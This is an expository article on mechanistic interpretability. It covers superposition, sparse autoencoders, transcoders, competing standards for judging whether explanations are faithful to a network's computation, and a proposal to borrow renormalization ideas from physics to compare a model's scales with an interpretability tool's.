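# Faithfulness of interpretability tools to a neural network's own computation and scales

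## Background: networks, features and the tools that decompose them

Interpretability is the area of AI research that studies what trained neural networks learn and how they arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers. Developers choose the training method, which sets these numbers automatically, but they don't choose what the network learns, and nobody has a list of its working parts afterwards. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that studies the network's internal computation and tries to identify those parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: breaking the network into simpler parts, describing what each part does, and testing the description. The first step produces a decomposition, which describes the network's activations or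 weights as a set of simpler parts. Researchers disagree about whether the network computes with the parts that current decompositions identify.

### Activations, weights and the residual stream

A neural network represents its input as lists of numbers and transforms them in stages called layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on the results. The weights are fixed by training, while the numbers computed inside the network, called activations, vary with the input. A list of n activations can be treated as a vector in n-dimensional space, so researchers speak of directions in activation space.

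Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token. Every layer computes something from these vectors and adds its result to them, and the running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all layers exchange information through it. Attention layers move information between tokens. Multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, work on each token separately. An MLP turns a stream vector h into

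W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂,

where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, b₁ and b₂ are fixed offsets and σ is the nonlinear function. A common choice for σ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The numbers that come out of σ are the activations of the MLP's neurons.

Because σ acts on each neuron separately, a neuron is a reasonable place to look for a meaningful unit. There is no similar reason to expect the axes of the residual stream to be meaningful, since one could rotate the whole space, and the surrounding weights to match, without changing the model's behavior. The stream also has to carry the results of many more neurons than it has dimensions. One MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues calculate that the first 25 layers of a 50-layer transformer have 100 times as many.

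### Polysemantic neurons and two hypotheses about them

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues found a neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the image classifier Inception v1, one neuron responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. An observer therefore learns little from knowing that such a neuron is active.

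The usual account of polysemantic neurons combines two hypotheses. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a property of its input as a direction in activation space, and the strength of the property as the distance along that direction. An activation vector is then approximately a weighted sum of such directions. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Simple linear classifiers can also detect many properties from a model's activations, and adding a direction to the activations can shift the model's behavior predictably. These results support the weak version of the hypothesis, that some properties have linear representations. The strong version, that all of them do, has counterexamples. In some models, for instance, days of the week and months of the year lie on circles in two dimensions. However,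 *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), points out that correlated one-dimensional features compressed into a layer could also produce a circle.

According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore represent many extra features, but with some interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others appear slightly active too. This works when features are sparse, meaning rarely active. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states that far fewer features are active on any one input than there are neurons, and that there are far fewer neurons than features.

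Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that this can happen. They trained small ReLU networks on synthetic data to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active on most inputs, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, in a pentagon. The network needs the ReLU to store more features than it has dimensions. Shi and colleagues work through a smaller case, with two on-off features stored at opposite ends of a single line. If each is active 5% of the time, a ReLU readout recovers about 95% of each feature's variance, while the best linear readout recovers only 50%, however rare the features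 are.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can arise without superposition. If two features each lie along one neuron, rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the features stay at right angles and do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues give a less obvious example, in which a single on-off neuron has to help predict the next token from four mutually exclusive features, each of which indicates a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the prediction is perfect a quarter of the time and a three-way guess otherwise, for an average loss of about 0.8. If it fires for two features, the prediction is always a two-way guess and the loss falls to about 0.7, so training would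 favor the polysemantic neuron.

The word "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as properties that people can understand, but that would exclude properties nobody understands yet, such as chemical structure that a protein-folding network may rely on. They tentatively preferred to define a feature as any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Questions of faithfulness need only a minimal definition, in which a feature is a property that the network represents or computes with, whether or not people have a name for it.

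### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer holds more features than dimensions, older techniques such as principal component analysis cannot list them all, because they return at most one direction per dimension. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns a longer list, called a dictionary, from the activations of the first. It approximates an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ,

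where the dⱼ are directions of length one, b is a fixed offset, and zⱼ is the amount of direction j present in x. An encoder computes all the zⱼ in one pass, typically by a matrix multiplication followed by a ReLU. Each unit j is a latent. It is a candidate for one of the network's features, and the separate word keeps the candidate apart from the thing it may or may not match.

Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to minimize, on average over a large sample of activations,

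‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|,

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term is the squared error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and the researcher sets its weight λ. One might expect the penalty simply to count the active latents, but that count does not change when a zⱼ changes slightly, so it gives gradient-based training nothing to follow. Barez and colleagues also explain why the directions must keep length one: otherwise the SAE could halve every zⱼ and double every dⱼ, which halves the penalty without switching off a single latent. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the largest values instead.

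The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on one layer of 512 neurons, and others have since trained 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. These figures are dictionary sizes, not counts of features. According to Shi and colleagues, the release notes for Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, warn that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features.

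Bricken and colleagues deliberately gave the SAE a simple encoder. They worried that more powerful algorithms for the same problem might recover features from the activations that the network itself cannot read. An SAE's encoder resembles an MLP layer, so it should be able to read roughly the same features as the network. This reasoning is sensible, but a later paper that repeated it did not test it empirically.

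A small example shows what an SAE does and where it can go astray. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and three features, with directions at 120 degrees to one another:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.866).

Shi and colleagues use this arrangement, which also appears in trained toy models. Suppose also that the SAE has learned exactly these directions, and that its encoder takes the dot product of x with each one (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) and sets negative results to zero.

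If only feature 1 is active, with strength 2, then x = (2, 0) and the three dot products are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU removes the interference, leaving 2, 0 and 0, so the reconstruction 2d₁ is exact. If feature 1 has strength 2 and feature 2 has strength 1, then x = (1.5, 0.866) and the dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. Only the first latent is active, so the reconstruction is (1.5, 0), with a squared error of 0.75, and latent 2 is off although feature 2 is present. If all three features are equally active, they cancel to (0, 0), which no method can distinguish from an input with no features.

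The dictionary could also have a fourth direction, d₄ = (0.866, 0.5), which points along the mixture of features 1 and 2. With z₄ = 1.73, d₄ alone reproduces x = (1.5, 0.866) at a penalty of 1.73λ. The true description, 2d₁ + d₂, reproduces x equally well at a penalty of 3λ. If that mixture is common in the data, the extra latent lowers the training loss, although the network in this example has no fourth feature. Similarly, in a two-dimensional space with one axis for red and one for blue, *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* treats the purple at (1, 1) as red and blue superposed, but a dictionary could just as well have a separate entry for purple. Which description is right depends on what later layers do with the vector, and an SAE trained only to reconstruct activations has no information about that.

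### Transcoders

An SAE rewrites a vector as a sum of parts, while a transcoder takes the vector that enters a layer, usually an MLP, and predicts the vector that leaves it. Both produce a sparse sum Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ plus an offset, but the transcoder's encoder computes the zⱼ from the layer's input, and its squared error is measured against the layer's output.

The change matters because SAEs describe the activations that go into and come out of an MLP, but not how the MLP turns one into the other. Sharkey and colleagues count this among the main limitations of SAEs. When transcoders replace the MLPs, the direct influence of an earlier latent on a later one is the product of how active the earlier latent is and how well its output direction lines up with the later latent's input direction. The weights fix the second factor, so a researcher can read off connections without running the model. These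 connections describe the substitute model, and they hold for the original only to the extent that the transcoders compute what the MLPs compute. Reports on the quality of the fit conflict. Dunefsky and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2024, found transcoders as good as SAEs or better at a given sparsity, whereas the Gemma Scope team found them strictly worse across six layers of Gemma 2 2B.

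### Yardsticks

L0, one of four measures that recur in this literature, is the average number of latents active per input. A lower L0 means a sparser description. In the example above, the true description of the mixture uses two latents, while the description by d₄ uses one.

Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstructions reproduce, calculated as one minus the mean squared error divided by the total variance. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction. The measure weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, which may not match how much that direction affects the model's output. Shi and colleagues cite an example from Braun and colleagues (2024), in which an ordinary SAE had 593 latents clustered around one high-variance direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output had two. Overwriting that direction at every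 position after the first token barely changed the model's output.

Researchers measure the reconstruction's effect on output by substituting it for the original activation as the model runs and comparing the predictions. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence expresses the difference as a single number, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the original model's probability for each possible next token and q is the altered model's. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the original model gives two candidate tokens 70% and 30%, and the altered model gives them 50% each, the divergence is about 0.08 (using natural logarithms).

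Ablation means removing or overwriting a part of the network to see what changes. The experimenter may set the part to zero, to its average value, or to the value it takes on some other input, and scores from different choices are not comparable. Barez and colleagues treat ablation as a test of necessity: if the behavior disappears, the network needed the part. A behavior that survives is weaker evidence that the network does not use the part, since other parts may carry the same information. In a 2023 experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, ablating a neuron that detects French text raised the loss of a 70-million-parameter model by 8%, but ablating such a neuron in a 6.9-billion-parameter model raised it by 0.2%.

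### The question of faithfulness

A tool can show parts that the model does not use even when it does well on the usual measures: few latents active at a time, meanings that people can put into words, high explained variance, and a KL divergence close to zero after splicing. The latent for d₄, for example, was sparse and exact but corresponded to nothing in the network. Similarly, a transcoder can match a layer's output without being mechanistically faithful, which requires producing that output by the same mechanism. A tool's level of detail may also differ from the model's. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a latent for scientists breaks up into latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer when the dictionary grows (an instance of feature splitting). Because the researcher picked the dictionary's size,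 the finer latents could reflect distinctions in the model or only the extra room in the dictionary. Greenspan and colleagues ask when such a decomposition respects the levels of detail at which the model organizes information, when it distorts them, and when it misses them.

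## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

Researchers judge whether an explanation of a neural network is faithful by several standards, some stricter than others. The weakest requires only that people find the explanation convincing. Stricter standards require it to reconstruct the network's activations, reproduce its outputs, or predict what happens when someone alters the network's internals. The strictest requires it to use the same mechanism as the network.

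### Plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers often confused plausibility with faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. A system can give plausible explanations without access to the model. For example, a text generator trained on reasons that people have written for similar decisions would produce convincing reasons for whatever the model decided. Nothing in that training connects the text with the model's activations, so there is no reason to expect that the activations could be recovered from the text.

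An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Its users would learn when to trust the model, but the highlights would be unrelated to how the model decided. They conclude that human judgment should not be used to measure faithfulness, because anyone who could recognize the right explanation would already understand the model.

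The same caution applies to the names of SAE latents. A person or a language model usually names a latent after what the inputs that activate it most strongly have in common. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that testing whether the name predicts when the latent is active cannot distinguish what the latent does from something correlated with it.

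### Reconstruction and outputs

An explanation meets the reconstruction standard if one can rebuild the model's activations from it with little error. SAEs are trained directly for this, as are natural language autoencoders, a 2026 method in which one copy of the model describes an activation in English and another copy turns the description back into an activation. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60–80% of the variance. Šekrst and Geld object that this score compares vectors and does not check whether the description is true. A description can identify an activation well enough to rebuild it and still be wrong about what the activation does.

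Good reconstruction does not guarantee the right output either. Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates with variances of 99 and 1, and the model's output depends only on the second. A reconstruction that copies the first coordinate and replaces the second with its average explains 99% of the variance but loses everything the output depends on.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found a milder version of this in Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google. It compared transcoders with a simpler substitute for an MLP that keeps only the most active neurons and applies a learned linear map to them. The transcoders reconstructed the layer's output better, but the pruned neurons gave a lower KL divergence from the original model's predictions. The comparison is a little uneven because the linear map was trained partly to reduce KL divergence,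 and without the map the pruned neurons did badly on both measures. Still, a substitute clearly does not need the best reconstruction to match the model's predictions most closely.

Researchers apply the output standard to circuits as well as to substitute layers. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) defines a circuit as "the minimal computational subgraph" that explains a model's behavior on a task. To test a circuit, researchers overwrite the activations outside it and check whether the behavior persists. This test cannot distinguish between two mechanisms that produce the same outputs. *Poking and editing the circuits* describes a toy experiment in which black-box tests could not establish which of the two best candidate circuits was the better explanation.

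### Agreement under interventions

A stricter test changes a variable inside the explanation, makes the same change to the corresponding variable inside the model, and compares the outputs. Suppose a model adds three numbers by computing a + b and then adding c, while the explanation describes it as computing b + c and then adding a. Their outputs match on every input. An experimenter runs both on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the intermediate sum in each with its value from a run on (10, 20, 30). The model returns 30 + 3 = 33, but the explanation predicts 1 + 50 = 51.

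Lindsey and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, and Šekrst and Geld treat this test as the best available standard. The model had correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a transcoder analysis suggested that it first identified the state as Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas latent and inserted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The latents belonged to the transcoder, but the original model produced the answer, so a badly wrong transcoder would probably have failed the test.

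*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) adds that the altered states must be ones the model's training covered, because otherwise the experiment may only show how the model behaves in states that never normally occur.

Agreement also depends on how the researcher pairs the explanation's variables with the model's. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) used a flexible nonlinear function to pair them. They could then align language models with random weights to an algorithm for predicting the indirect object of a sentence, and the interventions agreed 100% of the time. An untrained model has not learned any mechanism for this task, so the agreement must have come from the pairing function.

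### Mechanistic faithfulness

In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) describes mechanistic faithfulness as a concern about substitutes such as transcoders, which may produce a layer's output by a different method from the layer's own. He compares this to sorting algorithms, many of which reach the same result by different steps. Suppose the list is 3, 2, 4, 1. Insertion sort, which moves each number into place among those before it, has 2, 3, 4, 1 after its first step. Selection sort, which swaps the smallest remaining number to the front, has 1, 2, 4, 3. Both end with 1, 2, 3, 4 and agree on every other list, so comparing final outputs cannot distinguish them, though they would give different results if something stopped them early.

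Olah distinguishes modeling a network's representation, as an SAE does, from modeling its computation, as a transcoder does. An SAE's latents provide new coordinates for the activations. He thinks these may be awkward for following the computation but will not mislead anyone about what the activations contain. A transcoder can have readable latents and a small error on typical data, yet compute its outputs differently from the original layer, so it may produce different outputs on unfamiliar inputs. In his toy example, a transcoder memorizes a data point that the original layer treats like any other. SAEs may be more misleading than Olah's contrast suggests. The latent d₄ in the earlier example reconstructed activations exactly, but it was not one of the network's own features.

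Olah adds that a transcoder's computation can differ from the model's only to a limited extent, because it has to reproduce the model's activations after a single layer. If two sorting algorithms had to match in memory after every step, they would probably be the same algorithm. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives for each layer closely match the model's, over some distribution of inputs. This is much stricter than matching the final output, but it does not constrain what happens within a layer, which is where the transcoder in Olah's example differs from the original.

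Olah also separates faithfulness from simplicity. If a model represents some property along a curve, a dictionary might approximate the curve with many separate latents. The result would be clumsy but accurate. He thinks such clumsiness makes understanding harder, but he considers a lack of faithfulness more serious, since researchers can still learn true things from a long-winded explanation. His note is informal, and he asks readers to give its claims low confidence.

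Lucius Bushnaq, another interpretability researcher, has proposed a stricter criterion, according to a colleague. Every intervention on the explanation, such as an ablation, must correspond to a change in the original model's weights. Changes to activations can't count, because an experimenter can imitate any change to a transcoder by computing the changed output and writing it into the model's activations. A criterion that allowed this would not rule anything out.

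To see how much the criterion rules out, suppose a layer multiplies every vector in a plane by five, and the plane contains the three features from the earlier example, at 120 degrees to one another. A transcoder with one latent per feature reproduces the layer exactly whenever a single feature is active. An experimenter can switch off latent 1 and leave the other two working, but no 2 × 2 weight matrix M has the same effect. The three directions add up to zero, so d₁ = −d₂ − d₃. If M still multiplies d₂ and d₃ by five, then

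Md₁ = −5d₂ − 5d₃ = 5d₁,

and feature 1 comes through at full strength. The layer's input has three features, but the layer treats them all alike, and by Bushnaq's criterion it would be wrong to split it into three mechanisms.

The criterion also covers combinations. If an explanation lists mechanisms A, B and C, suitable weights must exist for the model with any one or any two of them removed. Twenty mechanisms would require about a million sets of weights. The criterion does not require the weights of the mechanisms to add up to those of the whole model, as some methods for decomposing weights do. Goodfire's *Interpreting LM parameters*, which promotes such methods, says that the mechanistic faithfulness of activation decompositions is not yet fully satisfactory.

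### Distance, inputs and tolerance

Any score for faithfulness also depends on how the researcher measures disagreement. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) showed that common scores can rank two explanations in opposite orders when the explanations pick out important parts of a model's input. Suppose a model approves a loan if the applicant has income and savings, or collateral and a guarantor, and one applicant has all four. Income and savings are enough for approval, but removing both doesn't change the decision. Removing income and collateral blocks the loan, although those two would not secure it by themselves. An explanation that names income and savings therefore scores higher on sufficiency, while one that names income and collateral scores higher on necessity. Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither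 score is correct until someone specifies what the explanation is supposed to show.

Measures of output can conflict too. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 51% and 49%, a substitute that gives them 49% and 51% has a KL divergence of only 0.0008 but changes which answer is more likely. A substitute that gives them 70% and 30% keeps the same answer more likely but has a higher divergence, 0.08. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, looked for such conflicts among circuits of equal size that four automated methods had found in language models. In 13–24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the lower KL divergence was worse at reproducing the model's behavior on new prompts.

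The type of ablation made a large difference in a related experiment by Geng and colleagues on altered versions of a known circuit for comparing years. The rate of wrong preferences was 4.4% when they overwrote the activations outside the circuit with values from other prompts, and 53.4% when they overwrote them with zeros. Part of that gap arises because they also used values from other prompts to decide which circuit was better. The type of ablation also mattered in *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, which reexamined three published circuits with a more precise ablation method and found two of them much less faithful than reported.

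The choice of inputs matters as much, because an explanation may work on typical inputs and fail on unusual ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained transformers on artificial tasks, such as checking that every closing bracket matches the latest unclosed opening bracket, and simplified the models' internal representations with clustering and dimensionality reduction. The simplified versions matched the originals more closely on data like the training data than on inputs that required systematic generalization. Sometimes the simplified version failed on new inputs that the original model handled, and sometimes it did better than the original, so a researcher who relied on it would have overestimated the model. The two can diverge when the simplification drops a direction that hardly varies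 in ordinary data but that the model needs for rare inputs.

*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) recommends testing explanations on inputs where the supposed mechanism should still work but shortcuts should not. The choice of interventions also affects how demanding a test is. In one test in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), the experimenter swaps internal coordinates at a rate p, and the test is much milder at p = 0.1 than at p = 0.5.

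Finally, the researcher has to decide how much error to allow, and whether to limit the average error or the worst-case error. A substitute that is exact on 999 inputs and off by 10 on the thousandth has an average error of only 0.01. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a worst-case definition. They call an SAE or transcoder δ-equivalent to the part of the model it stands for if no coordinate of its output is off by more than δ for any input in a given set, and faithful if δ is small enough. Researchers usually evaluate these tools on unaltered text. Ladner and Althoff also allowed for rewordings, and found a substantial gap at every layer of GPT-2, an older language model, for both SAEs and transcoders. But a small δ limits only the error in the output. Shi and colleagues note that the standard method for reading connections from transcoders does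 not calculate how such errors affect the connections.

### Degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, which means it will be wrong for some inputs. Some shorter descriptions do lose nothing, such as "the absolute value of x" for a layer that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). But there is little reason to expect such exact shortcuts throughout a large language model, and Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They criticize the habit of declaring a method unfaithful because of one counterexample, since researchers can find one for almost any method. Instead, they propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of the input space. Olah likewise expects mechanistic faithfulness to be a spectrum in practice.

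How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on its purpose. A circuit that accounts for a model's behavior on ordinary prompts may be good enough for debugging a common error. It may not be good enough for safety work. Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence* that such a circuit can miss a pathway that becomes active only on adversarial or unusual prompts.

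## A model's scales and a tool's scales

Any simplified explanation of a network leaves out detail, so a researcher needs a way to decide which details to omit. Physicists have a well-developed method for this, called renormalization, and Greenspan and colleagues propose adapting it to interpretability. Their question about a model's levels of detail is easiest to understand by starting with the physics.

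### Renormalization on a lattice of spins

The standard example is the Ising model, a simplified magnet made of many spins on a grid. Each spin points up (+1) or down (−1), and the coupling J sets how strongly neighboring spins tend to align. Finding out whether the whole magnet is magnetized doesn't require knowing the state of every spin. Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, describe how physicists remove the excess detail. They group the spins into 2 × 2 blocks and replace each block with a single new spin. This step is an example of coarse-graining, which means replacing a detailed description with one that has fewer variables. The new grid has a quarter as many spins, spaced twice as far apart. The physicists then rescale, taking the new spacing as their unit of length and working out what coupling the new spins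 need to reproduce the magnet's large-scale behavior. Then they repeat the procedure.

For a chain of spins the calculation is exact, provided one removes every other spin instead of forming blocks. In a long chain, the average product of two neighboring spins is tanh J, and the average product of two spins that are two places apart is tanh² J. Removing every other spin turns spins that were two places apart into neighbors, so their new coupling J′ must satisfy

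tanh J′ = tanh² J.

Starting from J = 1, four rounds give couplings of about 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. Neighbors agree 88% of the time in the original chain and 50.6% of the time in the final one. The final neighbors were 16 places apart in the original chain, and they agreed 50.6% of the time there too.

Repeating the procedure also shows which quantities matter at large scales. Physicists call a quantity relevant if it grows from round to round, irrelevant if it shrinks, and marginal if it stays about the same. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, give an example with images. They describe a family of images with a series of numbers: y₀ governs the brightness itself, y₁ governs how fast brightness changes across the image, and y₂ and later numbers govern higher-order changes. Replacing each block of b × b pixels with its average changes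 these numbers to

yᵢ′ = b²⁻²ⁱ yᵢ.

With b = 2, each round quadruples y₀, leaves y₁ unchanged and reduces y₂ to a quarter. After three rounds, y₂ is 1/64 of its original size, so someone classifying the images by their large-scale appearance can ignore it.

Lin and colleagues stress that this procedure makes sense only after someone has specified which properties are of interest. The temperature of a liquid is nearly enough to predict whether Alice will burn her finger on it, and the positions and momenta of its roughly 10²³ particles add almost nothing. A different question about the same liquid could need different variables. The measurable quantities that a simplified description must preserve are called its observables.

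### Implicit and explicit scales

Greenspan and colleagues distinguish two places where coarse-graining happens. In implicit renormalization, the network itself condenses information about its data, both during training and when it processes an input. They call the resulting structures "model-natural". In explicit renormalization, an interpretability tool condenses the trained network's weights or activations into a description that people can read.

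Their clearest example of implicit renormalization is the diffusion model, a common type of image generator. Its developers add noise to training images step by step, which obscures textures and edges before it obscures the overall composition. The network learns to reverse these steps, so it generates the composition first and the textures later. The noise level therefore orders the details of an image from coarse to fine. The developers impose this order, but the network learns how to represent the details at each level. The resemblance to physics is incomplete because a diffusion model transforms individual samples, whereas renormalization changes the description of a whole system in equilibrium.

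Language models have no such built-in order. They track some things that stay stable over long stretches of text, such as topic, setting, speaker and emotional tone, and others that change from word to word, such as grammar. So the length of text involved could serve as a scale. Kernel spectra, which rank patterns in a network's responses by strength, offer another. The two orders may differ, and Greenspan and colleagues consider the problem of relating them central to their program.

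Every scale also needs a cutoff, beyond which the description shows no further detail. In the Ising model, the cutoff is the spacing between spins. Because its size, data and training are finite, a trained network has an implicit cutoff, which is the finest level of detail it has learned to resolve. A tool has an explicit cutoff, which the researcher sets through choices such as dictionary size, sparsity or number of clusters. Greenspan and colleagues do not consider these settings to be scales themselves. If a network has a single natural scale, they expect it to combine several of the scales that researchers can currently measure.

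By their criterion, a good tool's explicit cutoff should match the network's implicit cutoff. The tool may stop at a coarser level, since a summary can leave out detail and still be correct, but it should not show finer distinctions than the network has learned. A mathematical blog post, Fruit of Preterition, proposes that researchers not choose the cutoff themselves but group the network's parts at a level marked by a gap in an operator computed from the network itself.

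### What a scheme takes in and returns

A renormalization scheme for networks would need the following inputs:

- a set of features, which may be any quantities computed from the network's inputs, weights, activations or gradients;
- a scale that orders them from fine to coarse, and a cutoff on that scale;
- one or more observables, such as performance on a task or the reading of a probe for unsafe behavior;
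- an error budget, which states how far the observables may shift.

A tool that followed the model's own scales would return a smaller set of features, ranked by how much they contribute to the observables, and a limit on how much the discarded features could change those observables. The smaller set might still be large, since Greenspan and colleagues think that networks, unlike magnets, may need many variables even for a coarse description. Present tools do not provide the limit. An SAE returns a list of latents and a reconstruction error, but does not limit the effect of what it leaves out. Such a limit would require separation of scales, meaning that fine detail can vary without changing coarse behavior by more than a stated amount.

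The observables also determine when to stop coarse-graining. In the chain of spins, the coupling eventually drops almost to zero, leaving independent spins with nothing more to summarize. Greenspan and colleagues expect that endless coarse-graining would likewise reduce a network to meaningless noise, so they would stop at the scale where researchers measure the behavior they care about.

### Respecting, distorting and missing a model's scales

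Greenspan and colleagues leave their question open and do not define "respect", "distort" or "miss". One possible reading of their criterion suggests working definitions. Suppose a model sorts its inputs into groups, and its later computation treats all the inputs in a group alike. A tool also sorts inputs, according to which of the tool's parts are active.

- The tool **distorts** the model's scales if it separates inputs that the model treats alike.
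- It **misses** a scale if it merges groups that the model keeps apart, and the merger shifts an observable by more than the error budget.
- It **respects** the model's scales if it does neither.

For example, a small language model might learn to recognize four kinds of famous people and treat everyone of the same kind alike. The observables are the probabilities it assigns to two words when given a name, and the error budget is two percentage points.

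| The name belongs to a | Probability of "equation" | Probability of "canvas" |
|---|---|---|
| physicist | 30% | 1% |
| mathematician | 32% | 1% |
| painter | 2% | 20% |
| composer | 3% | 1% |

A tool with one latent for scientists and one for artists would predict "equation" at 31% for scientists and 2.5% for artists, the averages of the merged groups. Neither figure is off by more than one point, so the tool matches the model's scales for "equation". It would predict "canvas" at 10.5% for all artists, which is 9.5 points off for both painters and composers, so it omits a distinction that matters for that word. Whether the same tool matches the same model's scales therefore depends on the observable.

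A tool with a separate latent for every person would reproduce all of these probabilities exactly, so comparing outputs could not reveal that it distorts the model's scales. It distorts them because this model does not distinguish Einstein from Goeppert-Mayer. In a larger model that does, the same latents could be correct.

A tool can also fail in both ways at once. If it split the names into two halves alphabetically, it would separate physicists from one another and group some of them with painters.

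In a real network, several features can be active on one input, and the network may treat two inputs alike for one purpose and differently for another. A tool can therefore be faithful to a model's scales only for particular inputs, observables and error tolerances.

### Four diagnoses of a failed scheme

Greenspan and colleagues suggest four possible explanations for cases where discarding fine detail changes an observable too much. One is that the scheme coarse-grains in the wrong direction. The alphabetical tool has this problem, and moving its cutoff would not help much, because smaller alphabetical groups would still mix professions until they had shrunk almost to single names.

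Another explanation is a badly placed cutoff. The tool with latents for scientists and artists has a sensible order but stops too early to predict "canvas". Splitting the artist latent into one for painters and one for composers would fix this.

The scheme may also define relevance incorrectly. In the earlier example of an activation with two coordinates, a scheme that ranked them by variance would discard the only one that affected the output. This is a practical concern because Greenspan and colleagues mention low variance as a sign that a direction is irrelevant to a model.

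The last possibility is a detail that physicists call dangerously irrelevant. It shrinks with every round of coarse-graining, yet removing it changes the large-scale behavior. Suppose a quantity m settles wherever −m² + um⁴ is lowest. If u is 0.01, m settles at a size of about 7, and if u is 0.0001, at about 71. If u is zero, there is no lowest point and m grows without limit. A network might have a similar component that pushes slightly against repetition. Removing it would hardly affect the prediction of any one word, but a long text might end up in a loop.

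All four diagnoses begin with an observable that changes when someone discards detail. They would not catch the tool with a latent for every person, because that tool discards nothing. Greenspan and colleagues also suggest checking whether small changes in the data, the network's initial weights or the chosen scale lead to radically different descriptions. This check could expose some invented distinctions, but probably not the one between people, because their names are in the data every time and the tool could always separate them.

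### How far the analogy with physics holds

Greenspan and colleagues expect "a rich analogy rather than a strict correspondence" between neural networks and renormalization in physics, and they do not expect to find a single canonical scheme for implicit renormalization. In physics, having several schemes is often harmless because many of them lead to the same large-scale theory. Their coauthor Dmitry Vaintrob goes further in a blog post, *Statistical localization in disordered systems, and dreaming of more realistic interpretability endpoints*, arguing that several equivalent pictures of a system can coexist at different levels of detail, so it matters much less whether an interpretation uses the "right latents". But he calls the post half a "fever dream" and says that he does not believe in the specific model it sketches. If different schemes for a network do not lead to the same large-scale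 theory, a tool could respect the model's scales under one choice of scale and distort them under another.

Networks also lack an agreed notion of distance. In a spin system, blocks of neighboring spins make good units because spins interact mainly with their neighbors. In a network, "near" could mean adjacent words, related examples in the dataset or inputs that produce similar activations. *Renormalization Redux*, an earlier post from the same research group, lists at least three competing scales (the network's width, its depth and some characteristic scale of the data) and leaves open what "local" should mean.

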